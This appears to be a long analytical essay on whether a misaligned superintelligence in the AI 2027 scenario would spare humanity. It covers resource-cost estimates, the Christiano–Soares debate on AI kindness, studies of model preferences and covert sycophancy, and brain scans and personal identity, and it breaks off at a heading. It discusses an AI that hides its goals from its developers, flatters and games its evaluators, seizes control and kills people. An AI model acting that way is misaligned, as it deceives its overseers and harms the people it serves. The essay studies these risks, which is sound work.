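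Yudkowsky's analogy shows only that having great wealth doesn't make someone willing to give any of it away. He isn't claiming that Arnault never does any good, and he says Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to." The analogy doesn't show that an AI would have no reason to spare humans. Yudkowsky has separate reasons for thinking that an AI wouldn't want to.

He also imagines Arnault spending $77 apiece on random things. Arnault would run out of money before he had paid for three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that, so any particular one would probably get nothing. This is an argument against expecting humans to benefit from an AI's random generosity. But humans in 2030 differed from an arbitrary possible project because they were already alive, Consensus-1 was already supporting them, and it had to do something about them either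 way. Someone who would never post $77 to a stranger might still drive around the stranger's garden, though a driver who didn't care at all would take whichever route was shorter.

Yudkowsky adds that the size of the solar system doesn't help even if the AI does care, because a fraction of the sunlight falling on the Earth would be enough to keep people alive. That is right for an AI that cares a lot. But size matters a great deal for one that cares only slightly, because it compares its slight concern with what it would have to give up. Suppose it would devote a billionth of everything it could reach to human survival, but no more. If it could only ever reach the Earth, that would be about half a square kilometre, and people would be in deep trouble. If it could reach 20 billion galaxies, that would be 20 galaxies.

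People on either side sometimes draw stronger conclusions from the resource estimates than they support. Sparing humans would take so few resources that a very slight interest in their survival could be enough, but a completely indifferent AI would still have no reason to do it. The estimates don't show whether a misaligned AI would have such an interest, or whether someone else might give it one by offering something in return.

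### When the cost stops being small

All the tiny numbers above assume a patient AI with no rivals that wants as much as possible from the reachable universe. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the AI could have to give up far more to spare humans.

An impatient AI, which cares more about what it gets soon than about what it gets in the distant future, would lose more from a delay. Greenblatt says in the Redwood Research notes that a very small motivation to spare humans would not be enough if the AI lost much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. That threshold is about 60,000 times Ord's figure, but a mildly impatient AI could reach it. An AI that valued each year 5% less than the one before would lose about 0.4% of everything it cared about by waiting a month, which is hundreds of millions of times more than a patient AI would lose.

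Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from a victory that takes years and more reason to accept a deal from humans in the meantime. Consensus-1's long wait suggests it was very patient.

An AI with rivals also loses more by delaying, as in Christiano's argument about war between AIs. If two AIs each double their economies every year, one that stops for a month to protect humans will be about 6% smaller than its competitor from then on, which might decide a close contest. The two could avoid this by agreeing to both pause. This problem did not apply to Consensus-1, which had no competitor.

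An AI could also care a little about humans but never act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organizations are bad at pursuing very small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when those priorities require few resources. Someone has to notice the problem, make a plan and persuade everyone else to work around it, which can take more resources than the priority itself. He considers such neglect plausible but unlikely in a superintelligence, which might find it easier to keep track of small things during a huge industrial expansion. Such neglect is particularly hard to believe of Consensus-1, which had been running a comfortable welfare system for billions of people.

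Goals about the Earth are harder to rule out. If an AI wants to cover this planet with laboratories, reserving 10% of the land for humans means giving up 10% of what it wants, and distant galaxies can't make up for the loss. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the Earth's surface in 2035 "Agent-4's version of utopia," but they don't say whether Agent-4 specifically wanted its utopia on Earth or built it there because Earth was the nearest planet. If it did want the Earth, sparing people would have meant giving up far more than a billionth of what it wanted, unless it moved them into space habitats and kept the whole surface.

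## Whether a misaligned AI would care slightly about humans

Delaying by a month to protect people would have reduced the resources Consensus-1 could reach by only about 17 parts in a trillion, so even slight concern for people could have been enough for it to accept the delay. An AI could have that much concern even if its developers had failed to give it the goals they intended.

Christiano and Soares argued about how likely a misaligned AI is to care slightly about humans in the comments under two of Soares's essays, *But why would the AI kill us?* and *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano used the word "kindness", which he didn't think was a great term, to mean caring about what existing weak creatures want. He measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on them. A very slightly kind AI would make a trivial effort for a weaker species but no large sacrifice.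 He set aside AIs that dislike people or have other plans for them, and disputed only the claim that an AI would care so little either way that it would use people for their atoms.

### Christiano's case for a little care

Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought people would spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. On the same scale, the month's delay would be equivalent to about $1,700 a year.

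Christiano also expects preferences to form messily. People have many wants that arose for different reasons and don't fit together well, and he suspects most minds are like this. The more separate wants a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one favours people. If a mind has n independent small preferences, each with probability p of being kind, the probability that at least one is kind is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To illustrate with numbers that aren't Christiano's, a mind with a thousand preferences has a 63% chance of at least one kind preference if p is one in a thousand, but only a 0.1% chance if p is one in a million. Having many preferences therefore makes some kindness likely if kind preferences are uncommon, but not if they are extremely rare.

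Christiano gives several reasons to think kindness isn't so rare in AIs. They learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and being kind to humans helps them do well in training. Humans evolved to be kind without anyone trying to make them kind, so a failure of alignment doesn't show that an AI has no kindness at all. Training is also unlikely to remove a slight kindness, because spending a trillionth of one's resources on others is too small a handicap to matter.

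Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, which is an obvious weakness in using their kindness to predict how AIs will behave. Human kindness may be a fluke, and people may be asking whether AIs will be kind only because humans happen to be. Christiano replied that this would be a fair criticism of someone who expected AIs to like art because humans do. But any species that built a powerful AI, whether or not the species was kind, would wonder if the AI was going to kill it. He argued that humans are therefore a fair sample, although a sample of one, because their kindness isn't what led them to ask the question.

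Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents that made humans kind, such as needing to trade favours and using empathy to predict what others will do. He concluded that aliens probably wouldn't share them and AIs almost certainly wouldn't. Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that if ten unrelated things each pushed humans towards kindness, they are likely to average out, and another kind of mind will probably have several such influences of its own.

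Christiano found one objection compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, and it might have removed their kindness if it had continued once they could work out when kindness didn't benefit them. AI training does continue as the system becomes cleverer. He agreed that an AI would eventually stop being kind if it trained for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability. Agent-4's training doesn't sound like that, because concern for people neither helps nor hinders much in hard technical tasks. A trace of kindness from earlier training might therefore survive.

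Others found the human example less encouraging. One commenter loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not have minded a future without them. Another pointed out that humanity may spend more than a millionth of its resources on protecting animals, but spends vastly more on eating them. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI that cared slightly about humans would treat them well. It applies less to Consensus-1, which has no use for humans comparable to our use of animals for meat.

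On balance, Christiano could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care a little, but not a chance as low as 10%.

### Soares's answer

Soares replied in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem." Most of the difficulty comes from two conditions he added, which a chatbot that is kind to its users today has not met. The AI has to care "in the limit of capability," when it can get almost exactly what it wants and no longer has to choose among options that people give it. It also has to care "under reflection," after it has examined its own drives and discarded the ones it considers mistakes.

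He pointed readers to two older ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so an AI won't become kind just by becoming smarter. The fragility of value means that a goal that matches human values in most respects but misses one can still lead to a terrible future. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argued that human niceness is full of detail because it was a rough correlate of reproductive success and could have developed in many ways. A very different mind would fill in the details differently, and humans might not recognize the result as niceness.

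Yudkowsky and Soares made a fuller case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice, since it might act that way for many reasons that won't last once it has more options. They accept that AIs' training text includes the idea of free people getting what they want, but they doubt that AIs adopt preferences from whatever they read about. Adopting preferences that way looks to them like a human quirk that might come from peer pressure and tribal life. They argue that an AI that did so would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven, unless something tilted it towards the things people speak fondly of. They also mostly don't expect such a preference to survive once the AI starts to reflect and modify itself.

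The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also distinguishes two possible meanings of partial alignment. An AI could have exactly the right concern for humans but give it very little weight, or it could have a concern that is only partly right, whatever its weight. Christiano's argument needs something like the first, because the fact that preserving humans would take few resources makes up for a low weight but not for caring about the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares think the second is far more likely, and that an AI's other preferences would distort any care it had for humans.

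The two sides are closer than this suggests. In his reply to Christiano, Soares called it "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he didn't count it as survival if the AI built an optimized imitation of them. Later, under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep existing humans and warp them rather than kill them. He still doubted that the AI would do right by them.

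Christiano thought Soares was making this sound harder than it is. Somebody who tries to help a creature and finds that it strongly objects will normally try something else. It may be very difficult to work out what humans would want after centuries of thought, but an AI doesn't need to do that to notice that they don't want to die. This seems right for an AI that is trying to help people by their own standards, but the argument doesn't apply to an AI that cares about people in some other way.

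Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, thought that an AI that started out kind might stop giving existing humans special consideration after reflection. He suspected that he himself, after enough thought, would see no reason to favor the beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others that could exist. He compared this to someone from a pre-modern society being surprised that later generations do nothing for the gods in the sky. Those generations have stopped thinking that "gods" describes anything they should care about, which is different from becoming callous towards the gods. An AI might likewise stop thinking that "what humans want" describes anything it should care about.

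Another participant answered that an AI with any kindness would foresee this and steer its reflection towards something still recognizably kind. Habryka replied that the process wouldn't feel wrong to the AI while it was happening. He knew people who had reasoned their way to moral views that horrified him but not them. But reflection can also preserve or strengthen a concern, and Christiano doubted that humans would lose 99% of their kindness to existing creatures by thinking longer. Habryka's argument is a reason to be unsure what reflection would do to an AI's kindness, but only a weak reason to be confident that the kindness would disappear.

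### A share of everything or a price in stars

If the AI does care slightly about humans, that could mean either that it values their survival as much as some small, fixed amount of resources, or that it would give up a small share of its resources to keep humans alive, however many resources it had. The two are easy to confuse because they lead to the same behaviour when the AI has few resources.

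Let R be the number of stars the AI could reach, and let c be the share it would lose by sparing humans. Let S be the number of stars it ends up with for its own projects, and let H be 1 if humans survive and 0 if they don't. An AI with linear value wants to maximize

S + vH,

where v is the number of stars it considers human survival to be worth. It spares humans only if v is greater than cR. The more it could reach, the more it has to care.

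Now suppose that each doubling of its stars is worth the same to the AI, so that it wants to maximize

ln S + kH.

Losing a share c of its stars now lowers the AI's utility by −ln(1 − c), which is almost exactly c when c is small. The AI spares humans if k is greater than c. This condition no longer depends on the total R.

Suppose two AIs, one of each type, can use only the Sun. Each would give up as much as a billionth of it to keep people alive, so v and k are both 10⁻⁹. By Yudkowsky's calculation, the gap in the solar collectors takes a little less than half a billionth of the Sun, so both AIs leave the gap and people live. Then both discover that they could reach 20 billion galaxies with about 100 billion stars each, or 2 × 10²¹ stars, if they killed everyone and left a month earlier.

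| | Linear value | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Most it would give up when it has only the Sun | a billionth of the Sun | a billionth of the Sun |
| Most it would give up when it can reach 20 billion galaxies | a billionth of one star | about 20 galaxies |
| What a month's delay takes | about 34 billion stars | about 34 billion stars |
| What it does | kills everyone | spares everyone |

The AI with linear value cares too little about people to spare them, by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁹. The other AI would have accepted about sixty times the sacrifice required. To spare people, an AI with linear value would have to consider them worth about a third of a galaxy, which few people would call caring slightly.

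A reader of Greenblatt's notes on takeover deaths raised this problem in 2025 with an analogy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. They need an extra reason to buy apples too, such as a taste for variety or getting tired of peaches. Greenblatt had put about 20% on the various reasons why a small motivation might not be enough to save people. The reader thought he had this backwards, since a small motivation makes no difference unless some extra mechanism gives it an effect.

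Greenblatt replied that he hadn't been assuming a taste for variety. He used "a small motivation" to mean a willingness to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, even after discovering how large those resources were. He would call the apples case a slight preference, which the desire for a galaxy could easily outweigh. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans, who just happened to be using some of the matter first. But he thought that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, and that this way of caring is natural enough for AIs to have it too.

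His definition answers the objection, but if a small motivation means being willing to give up the necessary share, then it is enough almost by definition. It remains uncertain whether an AI would have such a motivation. The reader thought that caring by shares suits humans, and minds that work like a parliament of smaller agents, but fits poorly with AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which repeat whatever earned them reward. Another reader said that indifference to scale would damage many of a superintelligence's abilities. Greenblatt answered that its preferences might be very inhuman and still not be linear.

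Agent-4 has many drives, so it looks more like the parliament than a single-minded maximizer. If those drives divided the universe in proportion to their strength, a drive with a billionth of the influence could get 20 galaxies. But they might instead agree to vote on each star separately, and then the weakest drive could lose every vote.

One reader suggested that an AI might want to give a similar tiny share to so many things that it wouldn't have enough for them all. Soares similarly said that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could do something for the fish that he liked better. Greenblatt at one point guessed that there was roughly a 50% chance that an AI would be slightly kind in the sense needed. After more discussion, he put about 35% on an AI caring enough, for its own reasons, to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on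 keeping humans alive.

### Killing before Agent-4 has made up its mind

Much of the debate is about what an AI would want after reflection. Agent-4 has postponed that question, and AI 2027 doesn't indicate that it has finished reflecting by mid-2030. Consensus-1 therefore kills the humans before Agent-4 knows whether it would want them alive.

This is a strange risk for a system as careful as Consensus-1 to take. Suppose Agent-4 will eventually decide, with probability p, that human survival is worth a billionth of its resources. Sparing people would then be worth p billionths on average and would take about 0.017 billionths, so it is the better choice if p is more than about 1.7%. Kokotajlo and Lifland are unsure how much Agent-4 cares, and 2% seems a low threshold. Consensus-1 may be using the brain scans to keep the option open with fewer resources, if Agent-4 would be satisfied with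 reviving people later. The calculation also fails if Agent-4 values resources linearly, because it would then have to care about humans enough to give up a third of a galaxy for them.

This assumes that Agent-5 and Consensus-1 serve whatever Agent-4 would decide on reflection. If they protect only the drives Agent-4 has already noticed, a slight concern for humans could be lost in the handover. Some participants in the 2024 discussion expected competition to have a similar effect, as AIs that were better at seizing resources replaced those that were worse. Greenblatt answered that an AI can care slightly about humans and still do everything necessary to gain power, so competition needn't eliminate that concern unless the competition became extreme. There are only two handovers between Agent-4 and Consensus-1, so the concern has little chance to fade gradually. But Agent-4 chose Agent-5's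 goal deliberately and could have left out concern for humans in a single step.

### Respect for people who already exist

An AI could care about humans in the abstract and still kill every living human if it thought it could make better ones. Consensus-1 may have done roughly this, given that the scenario has human-like creatures in 2035.

AI 2027 compares Agent-4's concern for humans to people's concern for insects. As a share of resources, even that might be enough to preserve humans, since conservation groups spend far more than $1,700 a year on bees and butterflies. But these groups protect species and habitats, and hardly anyone objects to killing a particular wasp. An AI that felt the same way about humans might keep their genomes and kill the living population.

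Respecting people who already exist is different from both kinds of caring in the formulas above. An AI that respects them doesn't weigh them against other uses for their atoms. It pursues its own projects within the limits this respect sets, and ignores those limits only if they interfere too much with the projects. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for a similar attitude in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. Carlsmith observed that it closely resembles a total utilitarian, who would fill the universe with whatever pattern produces the most value. Under ethical and political traditions, people should be nicer than that, and he stressed that this applies to how they treat others with different values as well as to what they do with spare matter and energy. He was writing about how people should behave, so his essay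 isn't evidence that AIs will behave this way.

Greenblatt thinks some misaligned AIs might care slightly about humans. He asked readers to imagine that humans stayed in control and met aliens who wanted to go on living on their planet rather than be turned into computing hardware. He doubted that humans would do anything to the aliens that was as bad, by the aliens' standards, as killing them. One reader tested this with a planet of conscious beings whose deepest wish is to build a machine that turns them all, including their children, into paperclips, and predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention. They probably would, but the humans of 2030 want only to stay alive, and that is much easier to respect than a civilization's wish to destroy itself and its children.

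Another reader called respect for existing agents a very narrow target among all possible minds. The reader said that if there were good reason to expect an AI to have it, alignment would be 90% solved, since developers would only have to amplify it. Greenblatt answered that humans have some of this respect even though it is a narrow target, and that an AI is reasonably likely to pick up a little even if its developers do only the alignment work that is commercially useful. Amplifying this respect would be harder than the reader suggested, because OpenBrain can't reliably tell real honesty in its models from a good imitation and would have the same trouble with respect.

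A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked whether someone afraid of harming an alien species by helping it could just leave it alone. That would be enough for most species on most planets. But leaving the humans of AI 2027 alone wouldn't save them from pollution, so Consensus-1's respect for them would have had to include protecting them from its own industry.

### What today's models seem to value

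Researchers have begun to measure the preferences of existing AI models, which might seem a better guide than arguments about all possible minds. *Utility Engineering* (2025) studied how language models trade off different amounts of goods, such as the lives of people in various countries or the wellbeing of particular individuals. The models chose between outcomes of the form "N units of X." From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each model valued each outcome, and they fitted a logarithmic curve for each type of good. Comparing two curves gives an exchange rate, which is how many units of one good the model treats as equal to some amount of another.

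OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It valued its own wellbeing above that of many humans, including the average middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some people. These priorities are odd and rather worrying, but they aren't indifference, because a model that will trade its own wellbeing against that of humans at some rate does value the humans.

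The logarithmic curves don't show that GPT-4o cares about humans in the way the AI in the earlier example does, even though a logarithm is also what makes that AI think in shares. The researchers chose the shape of the curves and applied it to numbers of lives. Whether an AI would trade human survival for galaxies depends on a different curve, the one describing how much it values additional resources for its own projects.

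Asking a model what it prefers may also reveal less than watching what it does. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports three forced-choice experiments on 20 language models, which had to carry out tasks as well as rank them. The models tended to avoid tedious work and preferred tasks similar to what they write when left to themselves. They also avoided questions where the honest answer would be helpful but unwelcome, which the paper calls covert sycophancy. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

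These preferences are about tasks, so they provide little direct evidence about whether a model wants humans to live. Christiano expected AI preferences to be messy, but the trend towards coherence suggests that they may become less so as AIs become more capable. Greater coherence doesn't by itself favour linear value, since an AI that always gives 1% of its resources to humans is perfectly coherent. Covert sycophancy is a more direct problem for Christiano's point about training. An AI that learns to please people may come to care about their reactions rather than their welfare, and Consensus-1 could get approving reactions from creatures it had built to give them.

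A slight tendency that shows up clearly in a model's quick answers could also disappear almost completely from the results of a superintelligence's long plans. The reader who used the example of fruit described a model that replaces galaxies with things, one of which is a preserved Earth. If the model picks the Earth once in every thousand choices and has 20 billion galaxies to fill, it would preserve about 20 million Earths. But if preserving each one takes three separate decisions, and the model has the same one in a thousand chance of choosing the Earth at each, it would preserve only about 20. With four decisions, it would probably preserve none.

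Agent-4 would be even harder to study this way, because it knows that OpenBrain is testing it, is hiding its goals, and would presumably give kind answers to every question about human lives.

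## What the AI keeps: human-like creatures, brain scans and genomes

In 2035, Consensus-1's memory bank holds human genomes and brain scans, and creatures resembling people sit in offices on the Earth it has rebuilt. Whether any humans survive in these forms depends partly on why the AI keeps them and partly on what counts as a person.

### The creatures in the offices

The AI Futures Project gives the creatures a single sentence in AI 2027, describing them as "to humans what corgis are to wolves." Corgis descend from wolves, but people bred them to herd cattle and later to be pleasant company. Breeding kept useful wolf traits, such as attachment to a pack, and removed much of the rest. The comparison suggests creatures with a human eagerness to please and little ability to object or leave. It somewhat understates the harm Consensus-1 does, because wolves still exist alongside corgis, while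 Consensus-1 kills the humans in this ending.

In another footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland borrow a term from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Lewis feared that a small group of planners, the Conditioners, would one day be able to "cut out all posterity in what shape they please." In the race ending, the Conditioners are the Agent-4 collective and its Chinese counterpart, and the creatures are about as literal an example of posterity cut to shape as one could ask for. (In the slowdown ending, the Conditioners are a committee of humans.)

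AI 2027 explains the creatures only by saying that their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. The footnote to that sentence mentions only the drives towards impressive research, knowledge and power. An audience doesn't obviously help with any of these, although research needs an audience to be impressive. Readers have to infer a drive to win approval from other parts of the scenario.

### How a grade turns into an audience

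Agent-4's drive to impress people most likely comes from the training of Agent-3, because Agent-4 starts out as a copy of it. OpenBrain first successfully trains Agent-3 to behave as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, then trains it on long, difficult tasks. Some habits help with nearly all of these tasks, and one of the AI Futures Project's examples is "impressing and flattering various humans". At first Agent-3 flatters people to be a better assistant. But reasoning this out each time takes computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves Agent-3 with a drive to impress people whether or not it helps anyone.

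*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a similar story about Sable, a fictional AI trained on mathematics problems. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, part of the book's online supplement, Sable keeps pursuing knowledge and skill for reasons that aren't purely about the mathematics.

Agent-4 then gets its own, much more intense training, graded by copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4. Kokotajlo and Lifland say Agent-4's goals centre on the kinds of things it often did in training, including "impressing various automated evaluation systems." The collective also goes through about a decade of its own history in two months, and its ideas mutate as they spread, so the original drive may have changed considerably by the time Agent-4 designs a successor.

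The last step becomes possible once Consensus-1 runs everything, because it can then choose who does the approving. While OpenBrain is in charge, Agent-4 can win approval only by doing things that OpenBrain's people and monitoring systems like. Consensus-1 can engineer creatures that find readouts exciting and approve every time, whereas real people get bored and ask awkward questions, and some would never approve of an AI that had taken over the planet.

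The early steps have some experimental support. The AI Futures Project cites an experiment in which Anthropic got a model to take biased actions because the model wrongly thought training would reinforce them. The last step is speculation, since no AI has had the chance to design its own audience.

The creatures' resemblance to humans is also odd, because machines did much of Agent-4's grading. An AI that only wanted a high score could presumably store a large number in a memory register, without any offices or living bodies. Perhaps the drive formed early, when Agent-3 was trying to look good to human overseers, and came to include details of that setting, such as the people and the desks. If so, Agent-4 wants something quite specific about human-like beings that does not include their welfare.

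The drive should even have given Consensus-1 a slight reason to spare the people alive in 2030, since many of them already trusted the AI and found it lovable. By killing them, Consensus-1 lost billions of admirers and then had to make new ones. It must have thought the new ones would be better, or been content to go without for a while.

### Care that comes out distorted

Soares had more or less predicted these creatures two years earlier. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that people would be safe with an AI that enjoyed having them around more than "whatever plethora of puppets it could build" from their bodies. They would not be safe with an AI that mildly liked humans but liked the puppets better.

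This is also why he refused to count an "optimized" imitation of humanity as survival. He compared the AI to people who decide to preserve the environment. They might well change it deeply, for example by ending wild animals' suffering or adjusting nature to suit their tastes. An AI that preserved humanity in the same spirit would end up with something that resembled humanity but was more to its liking.

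Yudkowsky and Soares develop the comparison in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Even people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or give an anaesthetic to animals that larvae are eating alive, because their dislike of suffering affects how they want to preserve nature. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably have "some edits" in mind, based on its other preferences.

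An AI that wants people to get what they want could still care about them badly. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's spite along with their love, or steer their development towards its own odd tastes. If it valued all animals almost as much as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of the many ways to care about humans badly, and say explicitly that they aren't predictions. They also imagine an AI that has every human value except a taste for novelty, which would repeat the same best day forever. The creatures in the offices, who watch readouts all day, live a similarly repetitive life.

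A commenter on Soares's post thought that language models had weakened this argument. A model rewarded for telling funny jokes without understanding what makes them funny might repeat a few popular ones, while a model that understood humour would be much more likely to stay funny in new situations. Today's models already understand human concepts when developers start shaping their behaviour, so the commenter expected the shaping to go wrong less easily. Soares agreed that they show some understanding of human values, but replied that the worry had always been about an AI that "knows but doesn't care." Consensus-1 illustrates the difference between knowing and caring, because it has a complete set of human brain scans on file and can hardly be confused about what people wanted.

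But the creatures are weak evidence for Soares's view. They are fictional, and a former researcher at Soares's institute co-wrote AI 2027, so the scenario and the argument are not independent. The creatures also may not be an example of distorted care. Someone who wants applause may not care about the audience, and replacing the audience doesn't distort the wish for applause. Seeing what happens to a small but real concern for people would require an AI that had one.

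Respect for people who already exist would be less prone to this sort of distortion. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expected AIs trained on human culture to develop this respect and to extend it equally to a species of octopus people. An AI with this attitude would have no urge to create humans if none existed, so it has no reason to look for an improved version.

The same commenter thought this respect could pass from one AI to the next. A messy AI with principles might build a successor that pursued its goals ruthlessly, but it wouldn't give the successor goals that violated those principles. This fairly describes the relationship between Agent-4 and Agent-5, except that Agent-4 seems to have no such principles to pass on. AI 2027's footnote on the creatures says that Agent-4 pursued honesty and harmlessness merely as means to other ends. AI 2027 also compares Agent-4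 to a chief executive who complies with regulations only when he must, and Agent-4 would want to be rid of a rule against harming people in the same way.

The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also argues that people living under a superintelligence need not be distorted versions of themselves. Physics governs everything humans do without coercing their will, and an AI could likewise shape the world around people while leaving their decisions to them. If it had decided to preserve humanity's future at all, it would have no reason to do so badly within the resources it had set aside. That seems right for an AI that keeps humans for their own sake, but Agent-4 seems to keep human-like creatures for their reactions, and independence would make them less suited to that purpose.

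### Humans as pets

People who expect something milder than extinction often compare future humans to pets. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2024) argues that humans shouldn't want to be pets. It starts from a famous remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Asked about humanity's future with computers, he said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

Some writers think that is the more likely danger. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that large differences in intelligence in other cases lead to submission and parasitism, and that AIs would probably domesticate humans much as humans domesticated wolves. But humans have also wiped out many less intelligent species, often without meaning to, so these cases offer less reassurance that humans would survive.

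In the public lecture *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, Jones (2026) begins with his own two dogs. They are well fed, get good healthcare, play, and do no chores, while their wolf ancestors hunted and took risks. In AI 2027's account of 2029, most people live much like these dogs. Consensus-1 kept humans as something like pets for about a year, then killed them.

*Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason to doubt that the arrangement would last. One of its central points is that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem." As with Soares's cows, people kept wolves because they couldn't build anything better for the job, but a superintelligence could.

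Pets aren't very efficient either. Modern corgis rarely herd cattle, and their owners could spend the money on something else, but they keep the dogs because they are fond of them. Consensus-1 could also keep creatures out of fondness, since it has the resources to run whole offices full of them for no practical purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI might want odd things, but they argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it would have to want human-like creatures in particular. They expect AIs to be so strange that they consider even a "terrarium" of happy humans a narrow and unlikely outcome.

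AI 2027 suggests an answer between the two positions. Consensus-1 ends up with pets, but they are not the humans who were alive in 2030. Domesticating wolves took thousands of years, during which the animals lived out their lives. Consensus-1 could skip that process because it had genomes and knew how to edit them. When Minsky imagined AIs keeping "us," he did not distinguish between keeping a kind of animal and keeping the individuals who already exist, and only keeping those individuals would have helped anyone in 2030.

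### Genomes and scans in storage

The memory bank holds genomes of all animals and plants, along with brain scans "when appropriate". If these are the only artifacts to survive, Consensus-1 kept no physical buildings, paintings or books. It could still recover a lot of human culture from the memories in the scans and from whatever its parent AIs had read.

A human genome fits into about 0.8 gigabytes. Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski showed in 2017 that DNA could store about 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, a separate genome for each of eight billion people would weigh around 30 grams. Consensus-1 could use these genomes to raise new humans and bring the species back. It couldn't bring back any particular person, because a genome contains no memories. Even identical twins, who have practically the same genome, are different people.

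Brain scans take up far more room, but still very little by Consensus-1's standards. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a human brain has about a hundred trillion synapses, or connections between neurons. At ten bytes per synapse, which is a guess, each scan would take up a petabyte, and everyone's scans together would weigh about 37 tons if stored in DNA. Even if a usable scan needed a million times as much detail, the total would be 37 million tons, which is negligible compared with what Consensus-1 launches into space. Keeping the scans therefore implies hardly any concern for the people scanned. Curiosity would be a sufficient reason to keep them, as would the thought that somebody might one day pay for them.

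Consensus-1 kills people before scanning them, which also suggests that it makes little effort to preserve them. In discussing his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt said the main drawback of keeping people as software would be a short delay while the AI rounded them up and scanned them before they died. Consensus-1 avoids even that delay. Brains begin to break down within hours at ordinary temperatures, and there would be many to scan. If robot production started from AI 2027's figure of a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubled yearly, there would be about 32 million new robots by mid-2030, or one for every 250 bodies. A superintelligence might be able to reconstruct what had decayed, but some scans would probably still be worse than others.

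Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that "arguably" only a few people died. For that to be true, the scans would have to capture whatever makes someone who they are, and someone would have to run them. Running a scan would also have to produce a conscious person rather than a convincing imitation, and that person would have to be the same person who died. The few who did die would then be those whose brains the robots didn't reach in time.

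### Whether a copy would be the same person

John Locke argued, in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, that a person goes wherever their consciousness goes. If a prince's mind entered a cobbler's body with its memories, the resulting person would be the prince. On this view, a running brain scan with a dead woman's memories and character would be that woman, and Consensus-1 would have interrupted her life without ending it.

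In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a machine that records every cell of a traveller's body, destroys the body, and sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. He then imagined a newer machine that doesn't destroy the body but damages the heart, so the traveller can talk to his replica on Mars while knowing that he will die within days. Most people feel that the replica is little comfort to the dying man. Parfit thought this death was less bad than they believe, because what matters in survival is that a person's memories, intentions and character continue, and they can continue even if the replica isn't strictly the same person. By his standard, what Consensus-1 did to people would be much less bad than ordinary death, provided it ran the scans.

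A file can run more than once, which is a problem for Locke's view. Bernard Williams raised it in the 1950s by imagining two living men who both seem to have Guy Fawkes's memories. They can't both be Fawkes, since they are two different people, and neither has a better claim. Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a person continues as whoever most closely continues them, as long as the match is close enough and there is no tie. On this view, someone would survive if Consensus-1 ran one copy of them, but not if it started two identical copies at the same moment. That is strange, since the only difference is an extra copy. Parfit took puzzles like this as a reason to care less about identity.

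Eric Olson's *The Human Animal* (1997) argues instead that each of us is a living organism, just as a dog is. An organism dies when its body permanently stops functioning, and no program running afterwards can be that organism, however much it remembers. On this view, everyone in AI 2027 dies in 2030, and the scans are at best very detailed records of them. People who believe in souls may reach the same conclusion for other reasons, or may think that no fact about brains or memories could settle the question. One reader of Greenblatt's notes suggested that many religious people would rather die than have an AI copy them.

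Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive as a digital emulation. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of academic philosophers, a little over half of those who answered thought that replacing someone's brain with an emulation would be death, and a little over a quarter thought the person would survive. Writing about uploading in 2010, Chalmers was most confident of survival when a machine replaces the brain gradually and the person stays conscious throughout, and scanning a corpse meets neither condition.

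Agent-4's own copies don't mind being switched off, and the collective carries on without them. An AI with that background could sincerely regard everyone's death as a pause if their brain scans were safely stored. AI 2027 doesn't say that Consensus-1 thinks this way, but this view would explain why the system scanned people's brains and was in no hurry to run the scans.

### Who counts as dead

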